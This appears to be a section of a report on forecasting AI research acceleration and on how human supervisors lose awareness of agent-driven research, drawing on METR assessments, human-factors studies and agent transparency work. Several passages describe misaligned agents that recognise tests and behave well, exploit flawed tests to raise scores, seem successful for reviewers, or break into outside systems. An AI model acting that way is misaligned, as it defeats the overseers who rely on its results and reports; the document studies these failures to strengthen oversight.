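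Outsiders can check little of this. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers. It also dropped a planned check of how it divides compute between capabilities and safety. The redactions explain only part of the uncertainty. METR writes that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations remained quite unsure what to make of it. Even Anthropic's executives, who can see everything, do not have a precise forecast.

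### Eight times the code, twice the progress

Companies publish several kinds of speed-up, and a supervisor who confuses them will forecast badly. By mid-2026, Anthropic's engineers were merging about eight times as much code as in earlier years. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, reported by gentic.news, the median respondent estimated that Claude Mythos Preview raised their output about fourfold. METR's figure for the speed-up in model progress is about twofold.

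These figures can be consistent with each other. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates how much faster researchers must be working if progress has doubled. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence. Progress comes from better methods and more training compute. If methods normally account for half to two-thirds of progress, and compute grows no faster than before, methods must improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast for progress to double. Cotra uses a wider range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the speed-up and AI's share of it.

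Finding better methods takes both labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally and only labour increases, speeding up research 2 to 3 times takes 4 to 9 times as much labour, the square of the speed-up. Easy improvements also run out sooner when research goes faster, so Cotra guesses that the labour multiple is currently about 10. Anthropic staff informally report about 12.

The calculation is only as reliable as its simple model of research, and staff estimates are weak support for it. In a survey by METR (2026), people estimated that AI made them about three times as fast but multiplied the value of their work by only 1.4 to 2. METR's staff, who study this question, gave the lowest answers. In April 2026, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* called it very unlikely that AI was as useful as having every employee work four times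 as fast. By July, METR's Thomas Kwa had inferred from the code figures that researchers' effective output had more than doubled, but colleagues disagreed (Kwa, 2026). An executive should base plans on measured progress in the models and use the other figures mainly to notice a change in direction.

### A steady trend at Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in October 2026 that its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, with no significant speed-up, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

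The following month, The News International reported that the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, had said that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains. Either the situation changed within weeks, or the index does not measure what he was describing. Supervisors can easily find a separate explanation for every model that beats the trend, so they need to decide in advance what result would convince them that the pace had changed, such as two models in a row above the forecast range.

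### Perplexity as an early warning

Capability indexes describe finished models. In November 2026, Pachocki proposed using perplexity, which is available earlier in training. It measures how well a model predicts the next fragment of text after pretraining, the stage before reinforcement learning. If the model gave every correct fragment a probability of one half, its perplexity would be 2, as if it were always choosing between two equally likely options. Researchers usually quote the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, which is lower when the model predicts better.

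*OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports that OpenAI's loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for the model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics. The decline steepened in 2026. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70 and wants developers to agree on limits they will not cross until they can better monitor AI behaviour. But he writes, "I don't know what those capabilities will be" (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). An executive with only this measure would know roughly when to expect new abilities, but not which ones to prepare for.

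Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December with his own company's loss figures. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, agrees that loss helps to forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but argues that it has serious drawbacks as a limit, including that it does not account for reinforcement learning. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) gives Kaplan's example of GPT-4o and o1, which both have a loss near 0.904 but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's capability index. Kaplan also warns that a cap on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous.

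Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimated how much progress would continue under a cap. Among reasoning models whose parameters anyone can download, capability at a fixed perplexity rose 52 percent as fast as the capability of the best such models overall (95 percent confidence interval, 35 to 75 percent). If the same held for the leading companies, which is uncertain, a cap could at most roughly halve the pace of progress. A supervisor who watched only perplexity would also miss about half of the progress.

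Comparing companies is harder still, because each measures loss on its own private code and splits text into fragments differently. If two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 100, but one splits it into 100 fragments and the other into 130, their losses per fragment are 1.0 and 0.77, so the second looks much stronger. Dividing by the number of characters instead would remove this distortion, but companies would still need a shared test text that stayed out of everyone's training data.

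Most of these objections apply to using perplexity as a limit across companies. Within one company, staff can keep the test and the fragments the same, so a sudden drop in loss is a good reason to test a model before reinforcement learning begins, though a steady loss is not a reason to skip those tests.

### Two tests of foresight

In August 2026, OpenAI discovered that a model in development might have critical cyber capabilities. The April 2025 version of the company's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, requires safeguards for such models during development as well as at release. It is therefore much better to discover such capabilities early.

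The discovery is still better evidence of perception than of projection, since the model already existed. To show foresight, the company would need a forecast, dated before the training run, that the model might reach this level. The company's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, so by August nobody should have needed a new test result to expect dangerous hacking ability. With such a forecast, executives could have prepared August's security restrictions on the Astra model, and the move of compute that followed, before they needed either.

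METR's May 2026 review assessed a forecast in Anthropic's February risk report, which argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker model, automating research in any field. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. Part of the evidence was a staff survey with a small sample, coarse questions and a framing likely to affect the answers. The report also counted one missing answer as negative. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied on the original report alone.

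METR agreed because of evidence that appeared after Opus 4.6 was released, including METR's own evaluations and the lack of reports of the model automating any important field. This evidence came too late to inform the release decision. METR also objected that the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it. Its November assessment found such an acceleration. Anthropic had asked about full automation, so it was less likely to notice acceleration before that point. METR recommended more leading indicators, meaning measures that change before the outcome does.

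In the public version of its August report, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but said it was still less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and said the true figure could plausibly be above 2. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied 1.97. Benzinga (2026) reports that Anthropic had become less confident in its assessment because its most concrete tests had begun to saturate, meaning that models scored too close to the maximum for the tests to measure further gains.

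A factor of two matters because of a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. By Cotra's account, the company meets it when progress is, or is expected to be, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and automation is a plausible cause. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold, while the company said in its stock market filing that it "may imminently meet" it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold. Because estimates run from 1.1 to 2.9, telling an executive only whether the factor has reached 2 leaves out most of what they need. It would be much more useful to give them the probability that the company has passed the threshold and the date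 by which it expects to have done so.

### Could AI-produced evidence give false reassurance?

A forecast of the next model's safety may soon rely mainly on research by AI agents. Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue that such a forecast, which they call an "overall safety assessment", could be badly wrong even if no agent is trying to sabotage it. The assessment estimates the probability that the next generation of agents is not secretly pursuing its own goals. It should be calibrated, so that a stated risk of 1 percent means an actual risk of about 1 percent.

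The argument begins with "fuzzy" tasks, which have no clear standard of success. One such task is judging whether a powerful model would cause a disaster if it had the opportunity, since researchers can't safely give it one to find out. They have to use substitutes, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, and judge what the results imply about the real system. People make systematic mistakes in these judgements. Agents trained on the judgements learn the same mistakes, and also learn to produce work that looks right to a reviewer, so the errors that remain are the ones reviewers are least likely to catch.

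Agents may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an agent that names a test file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested.

Combining results creates a separate problem, even if every result is correct. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that a model is misaligned, and that each of ten tests would miss the misalignment 30 percent of the time. A safe model passes every test. If the tests fail independently, a model that passes all ten has about a 1.5 in a million chance of being misaligned. Now suppose a misaligned model also has a 10 percent chance of recognising all ten as tests and behaving well. The chance that a model that passes all ten is misaligned is then about 2.4 percent, more than ten thousand times higher. Another hundred tests with the same weakness would barely change that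 figure. Agents can produce hundreds of tests, but tests that come from the same model and training data may share weaknesses that nobody has noticed.

Science usually corrects such errors when later experiments fail or products break. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment lacks this protection, because a company may discover its mistake only by deploying a dangerous model.

This last step is too strong for current systems. Agents misbehave in tests and in limited internal use, and companies have learned from incidents that caused no catastrophe. The argument is much more convincing for a model that can behave well until it has enough access to do lasting harm. Human research has similar weaknesses, as Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge. They count surveys of research staff as one way that people form a safety assessment today, and METR's criticism of the February survey concerned mistakes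 that people can make without using agents.

Whether agents make the problem worse overall is an open empirical question. Bowkis and colleagues give examples and reasons but don't compare error rates. A company could do so by planting known flaws in studies by people and by agents, then measuring how many its reviewers find in each group. It could also reduce shared errors by using models from different developers, though these models often learn from similar data.

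Even if the comparison favours agents, the argument implies that supervisors need to know which assumptions the evidence shares and what the forecast would be if the most important one were false. They can learn little about either from the number of favourable results.

### Would anyone see an extreme acceleration coming?

In July 2025, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) brought together people from AI companies, government, universities and civil society to discuss automated AI research. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports that those with strong views tended to form two groups. One expected rapid progress towards very advanced systems, and the other expected slower progress that would level off much earlier. They agreed that an extreme acceleration, in which each improvement in AI speeds up the next, was possible and that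 preparation should start immediately.

The workshop also concluded that such an acceleration might be difficult to detect or rule out in advance. The two groups hold different assumptions about how AI research works, so the same new data may fit both views. Someone who expects a bottleneck can accept that research is speeding up and still expect the acceleration to end later. Existing benchmarks could not settle the question, and companies voluntarily released most of the useful information. Toner and colleagues warn that a large acceleration could happen secretly inside a company, with few visible effects until the company's systems began to operate outside it.

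METR's assessment has since provided much better data, and the disagreement has narrowed but not ended. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, takes the result as strong evidence that AI will fully automate AI research sooner than he had thought, but only moderate evidence that progress would then keep accelerating without more compute. A doubling of the pace rules out the view that a shortage of compute for experiments would prevent any large speed-up, but such a shortage could still begin to matter later, which Davidson had always considered more plausible.

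Forecasters' recent record also supports the workshop's caution. Mowshowitz reports that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. *METR Time Horizons* predicted that growth would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. These forecasters study the question closely, and they underestimated the acceleration or may yet prove to have done so. It was even harder to see from outside the companies, because it is much clearer when the data include models that Anthropic has not released.

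METR showed that a moderate acceleration is detectable with enough access. But it dated the faster pace from October 2025 and published its finding in November 2026, about thirteen months later. If the pace doubled again in less time than that, a similar public assessment would be out of date by the time it was published.

### How far ahead can supervisors see?

Supervisors can foresee the next few days of research well enough if they require agents to state their plans, conditions and maximum costs. They can forecast the next model's general strength fairly well, but they are poor at forecasting the specific abilities and dispositions that determine which safeguards it needs. They are least able to judge the overall pace of research. Two leading companies disagree about whether their own research is speeding up much, and an assessment with unusually good access could not rule out anything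 between a slight acceleration and a near tripling.

Better instruments will help, but executives should not base large decisions on a single estimate of the pace of research. Before each large training run, they can write down the range of abilities they expect the model to have, what they will do if it reaches the top of that range, and which safeguards must already be working. A company that cannot say what it would do at the top of the range is not ready to start the run, even if a result near the middle is much more likely.

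## Why does awareness fall as more of the research is automated?

Supervisors lose awareness of automated research for three reasons. Agents produce more than people can read, people learn less from watching work than from doing it, and people who stop doing the work may lose the skill to judge it. A laboratory can partly solve the first problem by hiring more reviewers, but this does little about the other two if the new reviewers also only watch.

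### More output than people can read

*Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* (Lermen, 2026) estimates that ten thousand agents, each producing about 1,000 tokens (fragments of text) a second, would write nearly a trillion tokens a day. A thousand people reading full time at 250 words a minute would get through about 100 million words a day, averaged over the week, so the agents would write roughly 10,000 times as much as the people could read. Lermen calculates that this ratio would reach about a million within four years if computing capacity kept growing at its recent rate.

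The estimate assumes fast hardware and agents that hardly ever wait, but a figure 99 percent lower would still be a hundred times more than people could read. Supervisors don't need to read everything, just as the head of a laboratory has never read every line of their colleagues' code. But those colleagues understood what they had done and could mention a problem without being asked. When agents do the work, someone or something has to choose what people see, and at this scale AI systems would have to do most of the choosing and summarising.

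It is easier to plan around the number of agents that one person can look after, which robotics researchers call fan-out. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, calculate it from two times. One is how long a robot can work unattended before its performance drops below an acceptable level, and the other is how long a person needs to get it working well again:

fan-out = (unattended time ÷ attention time) + 1

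Suppose an agent can run for 60 minutes and then needs 10 minutes of attention. While it runs, the supervisor has time for six other agents, so one person can handle seven. But a supervisor who has just dealt with six other experiments has probably forgotten the details of this one. If regaining the context takes another 10 minutes, each agent needs 20 minutes of attention and one person can handle only four. Olsen and Goodrich expect this kind of delay to grow with the number of robots, because the operator has to remember the state of each one.

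These are upper limits, since a supervisor with seven agents would be busy all the time. In several studies of people supervising machines, performance got significantly worse once they were busy more than 70 percent of the time. If supervisors stayed below that level, the limit of seven agents in the example would fall to four, and the limit of four would fall to two.

### Time lost because nobody noticed

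Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added the time that a machine spends waiting for a person:

fan-out = unattended time ÷ (attention time + waiting time) + 1

A machine may wait because the operator is busy with another one, or because the operator has not noticed that it needs help. If each agent in the example waits an average of 10 minutes, the limit falls from four to three.

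Cummings and Mitchell had twelve people supervise four simulated drones each. Every participant flew two half-hour missions, one with 7 events that required a new plan and one with 13. On average, the drones waited 264 seconds because operators had lost awareness, 82 seconds while operators worked out what to do, and 35 seconds because operators were busy with another drone. Including this waiting time lowered the estimated number of drones one person could supervise by 36 to 67 percent, depending on how much the software helped.

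The smallest drop was in the most automated version, in which the software armed and fired weapons unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds. In another version, the software highlighted busy periods and suggested changes to the schedule. Operators became so absorbed in perfecting the schedule that they neglected the drones. A tool for optimising compute budgets could distract research leads in the same way.

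Only three people used each version, so the percentages are rough. The researchers also inferred lost awareness from inactivity while a drone needed help, though some of those operators may have been thinking. Still, the gap between 264 and 35 seconds is large enough to suggest that operators lost more time by not noticing problems than by being too busy to deal with them.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites a scale of AI adoption by Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code. In July 2026, Cherny placed Anthropic on the third step, where people manage by exception, meaning that they intervene only when something seems wrong. This takes less of their attention, but it works only if they notice the problems. On the fourth step, which he said the company was moving towards, hundreds to thousands of agents run at once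 and Claude starts most of them.

### Why fan-out does not measure understanding

Fan-out measures how many agents a person can keep busy. In the example, a supervisor who approves every request in one minute without reading it would have a fan-out of 61, compared with four for a careful colleague. A company that judges supervisors by fan-out could therefore rate them as more capable when they understand less of the work.

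The formula also depends on the robot's apparent current performance, and Olsen and Goodrich warn that such measures can be very wrong. Their example is a robot that gets steadily closer to its target while driving into a dead end. Similarly, an agent can raise its test score by exploiting a flaw in the test. Its unattended time looks long because the score keeps rising, and the supervisor has no reason to check on it.

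People may also misjudge how long an agent can work alone. *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) separates the time a robot can manage by itself from the time a person thinks it can. The paper tests its model against the two most common ones, both of which overestimated fan-out. The further people's estimates were from the robots' real ability, the further the number of robots they supervised fell below the number they could have supervised. In the first example, a supervisor who wrongly believed the agents needed checking every 20 minutes could handle only three. One who left them for two hours would get an hour of bad work from each before finding out. Agents' abilities change with every new model, so supervisors have to keep relearning when to check.

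### Larger changes and thinner reviews

Nobody has published a direct measurement of how much agents' output exceeds supervisors' attention inside a leading AI company. Bodkin and colleagues studied the closest public equivalent, code review in open-source AI projects, where people can comment on particular lines of each proposed change before the project accepts it. They compared the first quarter of 2024 with October 2025 to June 2026, using data from 2,135 repositories (stores of a project's code) belonging to 224 organisations.

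Among 337 regular contributors, the median amount of code submitted rose by 183 percent between the first quarter of 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. For those with detectable AI use, it rose by 202 percent. The table shows what happened to reviews of accepted changes, excluding a few very high-volume accounts. The second and third rows are calculated from the study's monthly totals.

| | Early 2024 | June 2026, no AI use detected | June 2026, AI use detected |
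|---|---|---|---|
| Share of changes that another person reviewed | 77% | 79% | 71% |
| Lines of code per reviewed change | About 370 | About 600 | About 770 |
| Comments per reviewed change | 1.45 | 1.10 | 1.11 |
| Comments per thousand lines | 3.96 | 1.82 | 1.44 |

Comments per thousand lines thus fell to 46 percent of the earlier rate for changes without detected AI use, and to 36 percent for those with it. Most of the fall comes from changes getting far larger. Reviewers still look at about the same share of changes as before and write only about a quarter fewer comments on each. The lower review rate for AI-assisted changes may not mean much, because it disappears when the analysis weights projects by their number of active contributors.

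People reviewed a much smaller share of the changes from 42 accounts that used automation tools to submit changes in bulk. Each of these accounts had at least 300 changes accepted in one of the quarters studied. People reviewed about half of these accounts' changes in early 2024 and 20 percent by June 2026, although they still reviewed 44 percent in repositories that had been active throughout. Over the same period, these accounts' share of all accepted changes rose from about 5 to 15 percent.

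Fewer comments per line do not prove that reviewers understand less, because automated reviewers may catch small mistakes first, and some of the added lines are in software-generated files that people don't normally read. Comments also declined on changes with no sign of AI use, though many of those changes probably involved AI that left no trace. The study detected AI use in only 17 percent of changes by the end, and the true share may be higher. Companies may also review their private code more or less carefully than open-source projects review theirs.

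Some staff at the companies have described this loss themselves. Bodkin and colleagues quote OpenAI's Daniel Selsam, who wrote that researchers are "losing the ability and the will to take true ownership" of research driven by models, and that he barely looks at raw code any more. Another OpenAI researcher, who posts under the name roon, wrote that staff had little choice but to ask one Astra model to read the output of another. He said people were still reading the code one or one and a half model generations earlier. The Anthropic employee who described days of having no idea what they had been doing is a third example.

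Three statements cannot show how common the experience is. People who feel in control have less reason to write about it, but people who have lost track of their work do not always realise it. The statements are most useful for what they add to the code review data. Selsam describes depending on models "even to perceive the world", which means the loss affects the first level of awareness as well as the second.

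### Watching instead of doing

A supervisor with only one agent and plenty of time could still lose awareness. Human factors researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem. People who watch automation know less about the situation than people who do the task, and they recover more slowly when the automation fails. Endsley says they struggle to keep track of both the automation and the system it controls. One of her examples is an Airbus A320 that crashed near Strasbourg in 1992. The crew may have meant to set a descent angle of 3.3 degrees while the autopilot was in a mode where the entry meant 3,300 feet per minute. A researcher could make a similar mistake by giving an agent an instruction that would be harmless on a test dataset while the agent is working on the shared one.

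*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains why operators of process plants lose awareness as their work is automated. Designers automate the parts of a job that they can, and leave the operator to watch the system and take over when it fails. Watching is hard because even motivated people cannot concentrate for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. Taking over is hard because the operator needs an up-to-date picture of the process and has not been building one. Bainbridge noted that operators of manually controlled plants would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. She based her argument on existing studies and industrial practice rather than an experiment of her own.

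In 1995, Endsley and Esin Kiris studied how automation affects awareness. Participants made navigation decisions at one of five levels of control, from working by hand to full automation. In the automated conditions, an expert system, a program that recommends decisions, helped them until it failed and they had to continue alone. Participants who had worked with more automation had poorer awareness, and those with poorer awareness tended to decide more slowly after the failure. They mainly lost comprehension, and still perceived the basic facts about as well as participants who had worked with less automation.

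Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely cause of the lost awareness was the shift from active to passive processing. A person who has to choose the next step must work out what the facts mean, but a person watching a program choose can follow along without doing that. This is a serious problem for research supervisors, who may approve one reasonable-looking step after another without working out what the correct facts on their dashboard mean. Participants who kept more control over the decisions lost less awareness, so how a laboratory divides decisions between people and programs matters as well as how much it automates.

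*Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) is a meta-analysis of 18 experiments. More automation improved routine performance and, less strongly, reduced workload. It also reduced situation awareness and made people perform worse when the automation failed. The harm was most likely when automation went from helping people analyse information to choosing what to do. In a laboratory, this is roughly like moving from an agent that plots the results to one that picks the next experiment.

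Not every experiment fits this pattern. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), by Endsley and David Kaber, thirty people did a simulated control task at various levels of automation. Their awareness was higher when the computer chose among the options, perhaps because they had more time to watch. But they recovered badly from failures if the computer had also been carrying out the actions. Agents in AI laboratories often both choose the actions and carry them out. Research projects also last much longer than laboratory simulations, so supervisors have more time both to lose track of the work and to catch up.

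Automation that usually works also gives people less reason to check it. Lermen expects supervisors to stop double-checking after the first few rounds of good results, as people do with other kinds of automation. If one result in 200 is wrong, a supervisor who checks ten a day will find an error about once a month. When better agents cut the error rate to one in 2,000, the supervisor will go most of a year between errors, and checking will feel like a waste of time even if a single error could do serious damage.

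### Would research supervisors miss the same things as pilots?

*Sources of Situation Awareness Errors in Aviation* (Jones and Endsley, 1996) classified the awareness errors in reports to a US aviation safety database. It found that 76 percent were errors of perception, about 20 percent were errors of comprehension and about 3 percent were errors of projection. A laboratory guided by these figures would spend most of its effort on better displays and alerts.

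The share of errors that occur at perception is probably lower in research than in aviation. A pilot who reads the altimeter correctly usually knows what the number means, because training and procedures define it in advance. A researcher can read a test score correctly and still not know whether it reflects a better model, a leaked test question or luck. Most research data also stay in a log until someone looks, whereas pilots have only seconds or minutes to take in changing instruments. People can report only the errors they discover, and a researcher who misinterprets an experiment may never find out, while a pilot who misreads an altitude often does within minutes.

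The share varies even within aviation. Among the air traffic controller errors that Endsley and Rodgers cite, misreading the radar display was much less common than misusing data already on it.

One part of Jones and Endsley's result probably does apply to automated research. In about 35 percent of the errors, the largest single group, the information was available but the person did not look at it. Anthropic had the transcript of an agent's break-in for about seven months before finding the case, which is a research example of the same failure.

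### Losing the skill to judge the work

Supervisors who look at the right result at the right time still need to recognise what is wrong with it. People learn much of this skill from their own failed experiments and broken code, and they get less of that experience when agents do the work. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested the effect on software developers.

Shen and Tamkin gave 52 developers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library that none of them had used. Half, chosen at random, had an AI assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone had instructions and could search the web, and then took a quiz without AI. The group with the assistant scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, which they report as a 17 percent difference, and did not finish the tasks significantly faster. In an earlier pilot with 20 people, the AI group finished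 faster, and the effect on quiz scores was more than twice as large.

The widest gap was on questions about debugging, the skill a person most needs to check an agent's code. Developers without the assistant ran into a median of three errors, compared with one for those who had it. Shen and Tamkin think the group without the assistant probably learned more by resolving these errors.

Scores seem to have depended heavily on how people used the assistant. Four developers who left all the coding to it finished fastest, in 19.5 minutes on average, and scored 39 percent. Seven who asked it only about concepts took 22 minutes and scored 65 percent. Two let it write the code and then questioned it until they understood the result, and they scored 86 percent. These groups are tiny and the developers chose their own approach, so the differences may partly reflect the developers themselves. But the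 last group's sessions looked almost the same as the first group's until the follow-up questions began, so a company that recorded only who wrote the code couldn't tell the two groups apart.

The study measured how well people learn something new in about an hour and did not test whether experts lose what they already know. It is still relevant to experts, because developers with seven or more years of experience also scored lower with AI, and AI researchers constantly have to learn new methods. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to have a larger effect than the chat assistant they used, since agents require even less of the person.

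Other experiments have had mixed results. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes one with 211 participants in which access to an assistant raised later unaided scores by 0.27 standard deviations. The gains were mostly among people who used it to explain concepts. In another set of trials, with 1,222 participants in total, AI help lowered later unaided performance by about 0.42 standard deviations, mostly among people who asked for solutions instead of hints. The experiments suggest that delegation harms learning more than AI use in general does, and supervisors of agents mostly delegate.

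People who are already skilled may lose their skills through lack of practice. Bainbridge observed that the first operators of automated plants had learned their skills by running the plants by hand, and that later generations could not be expected to have them. Most people who now supervise research agents learned to build and debug models before agents could do it for them. A company may therefore see little decline in its reviewers' judgement for several years, and then have trouble replacing those reviewers.

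People may not keep to the obvious remedy of practising without AI. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot, 35 percent of the people told not to use AI used it anyway. In the second, about 25 percent did, despite explicit warnings. The researchers had to move to a platform where they could record participants' screens.

Loss of skill also makes the volume problem worse. If an out-of-practice supervisor needs 30 minutes instead of 20 to judge an agent's work, they can handle only three agents instead of the four in the earlier example. Under pressure to keep all four running, they would have to judge each agent's work less carefully.

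### The case that automation improves oversight

Awareness need not fall just because agents do more. Chan and colleagues set out several ways in which automation could help:

- Agents leave much fuller records than people do, including logs, written reasoning and the internal activity of the model.
- A company can monitor agents continuously, which would be impractical and socially unacceptable with human researchers.
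- Researchers who no longer write routine code or run experiments have more time for oversight.
- AI could speed up the development of better oversight tools.
- More capable agents could make fewer errors than people, so that their work needs less checking.

They compare this with high-level programming languages, which let people write more complex software that still behaves roughly as intended, although hardly any programmers read the resulting machine instructions. The comparison shows that people can safely ignore some of the detail, but it works less well for agents. A compiler, which produces those instructions, has a precise task and rarely makes mistakes, while an agent often has to interpret a vague request and may be rewarded for appearing to succeed.

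The argument about records is stronger, because a supervisor who suspects a problem can use them to reconstruct an agent's work in far more detail than a human colleague could remember their own. But records help only with the work someone goes back to check, and knowing what to look for takes skill.

Chan and colleagues call the difference between how much oversight the research needs and how much it gets the oversight gap. Automation can increase both amounts. Suppose a team's work needs 100 hours of review a week and gets 80, a gap of 20 hours. Agents then triple the work that needs review, to 300 hours, while better tools let the team do the equivalent of 200 hours. The team now provides two and a half times as much oversight as before, but the gap has grown to 100 hours.

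The gap can grow even if the amount of work stays the same. Agents may produce results that are harder to understand, or progress may become so fast that each decision has larger consequences and people have less time to make it. A company could also respond to automation by employing fewer researchers, leaving fewer people able to check the work.

This account fits the code review data better than simple neglect does. With high-volume accounts excluded, reviewers wrote about twice as many comments in total in June 2026 as in January 2024, on about five times as much reviewed code. Part of that growth comes from projects that became active between those dates, but the direction is the same in repositories that were active throughout. Reviewers provided more oversight than before, but the need for it appears to have grown faster.

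Whether the gap closes depends partly on how researchers use the time that agents save them. Chan and colleagues point out that researchers could spend it making models more capable, which would further increase the need for oversight. They recommend that companies track how researchers divide their time. A company that claims automation has freed its staff to supervise should be able to show that they now spend more hours examining agents' work.

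## Can AI systems tell supervisors what they need to know?

Agents that produce more work than people can read could also summarize it. Each agent would report what it is doing, why, and what it expects to happen, so a supervisor would read one page instead of a week of logs. Human factors researchers worked out what such a report should contain years before language models could write one, and tested the idea on people supervising vehicles and ships. Those experiments show that good explanations help people, but studies of agent-written papers are a better guide to whether a research agent's explanations are true.

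### The agent transparency model

*Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014), from the US Army Research Laboratory, adapts Endsley's three levels of situation awareness to the information an agent gives its operator. At the first level, the agent reports its current state, its goals and the actions it proposes. At the second, it gives the reasoning behind those actions and the constraints it considered. At the third, it reports what it predicts will happen, how likely it is to succeed, and how uncertain the prediction is.

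In Endsley's model each level builds on the one below, but here an operator can sometimes skip a level. An operator in a hurry may need only the proposed action and its likely outcome. Monitoring staff are often in a hurry when deciding whether to stop an agent, and they can ask for the reasoning afterwards.

The model covers only what the operator needs to know about the agent. A research lead could get a perfect report from one agent and still not know that another team tried the same idea last month.

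Chen and colleagues point out in the Army report that greater transparency should lower people's trust in an agent if the agent is unreliable. They want operators to accept the agent's advice when it is right and override it when it is wrong. An experiment that tests this has to include some bad advice, because otherwise the people who accept everything get the best score.

### Experiments with operators

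Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management*, had participants play the operator of a mixed group of unmanned vehicles. For each mission, an agent recommended a first and a second choice of plan. Each participant completed one block of eight missions at each of three levels of transparency. The agent was wrong in three of every eight missions because of outside information, such as the commander's intent, so a person who always followed it would have been right in five.

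Participants performed better when the agent was more transparent, and their workload and response times did not increase. Earlier studies had found that transparency required more time and effort from operators. Participants also trusted the agent more when it was more transparent. The agent was wrong equally often in every block, so the increase in trust would be worrying if participants' decisions had not also improved.

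*Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (2017) describes two experiments in which operators' trust rose as the agent became more transparent, but did not rise further when the display also showed the agent's uncertainty.

Professionals seem to benefit as well. In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload*, van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues asked 34 nautical navigators to interpret information from an autonomous collision-avoidance system. According to van de Merwe's dissertation, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, transparency affected the navigators' situation awareness and performance but not their mental workload. A systematic review, *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, concludes that supervisors can be expected to perform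 better when an agent presents the information behind its decisions, if the display is well designed.

*Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* notes some exceptions, including studies that found no benefit and others in which the explanations made people more inclined to agree with the advice, so they used it less well. The second problem is the larger danger in AI research, because language models are very good at writing persuasive explanations. The agents in these experiments were also not rewarded for looking successful, whereas a research agent may have been during training.

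### A report format for research agents

No known published source turns the model into a report format for research agents. The table below does so, using invented entries for an agent that is studying how to order a model's training problems.

| Level | Field | Invented entry | Independent check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Actions | Question and owner | Does a small model learn mathematics better if it sees easy problems first? Set by a named researcher on Monday | Compare with the original request |
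| 1. Actions | Runs so far | 14 started: 10 finished, 3 crashed, and the agent stopped 1 early | Compare with the log of the scheduler, the program that assigns chips to jobs |
| 1. Actions | Next step | One run on a larger model on Thursday, using 9,000 chip-hours | Look in the scheduler's queue and cap the run at 9,000 |
| 2. Reasoning | Result | Easy first, 61.8 percent; random order, 60.9 percent; average of five runs each, with links to all outputs | Recompute both averages from the model's raw answers |
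| 2. Reasoning | Reason for the choice | It was the cheapest of four ideas | Check the four cost estimates |
| 2. Reasoning | Main weakness | Identical runs differ by up to 1.2 points, so the gain may be chance | Recompute the spread or repeat the runs |
| 3. Outcomes | Forecast | 70 percent chance of a gain of at least 0.5 points on the larger model | Compare with the result afterwards |
| 3. Outcomes | Stopping rule | Stop if the larger model is behind after 3,000 chip-hours | Have separate software enforce the rule |

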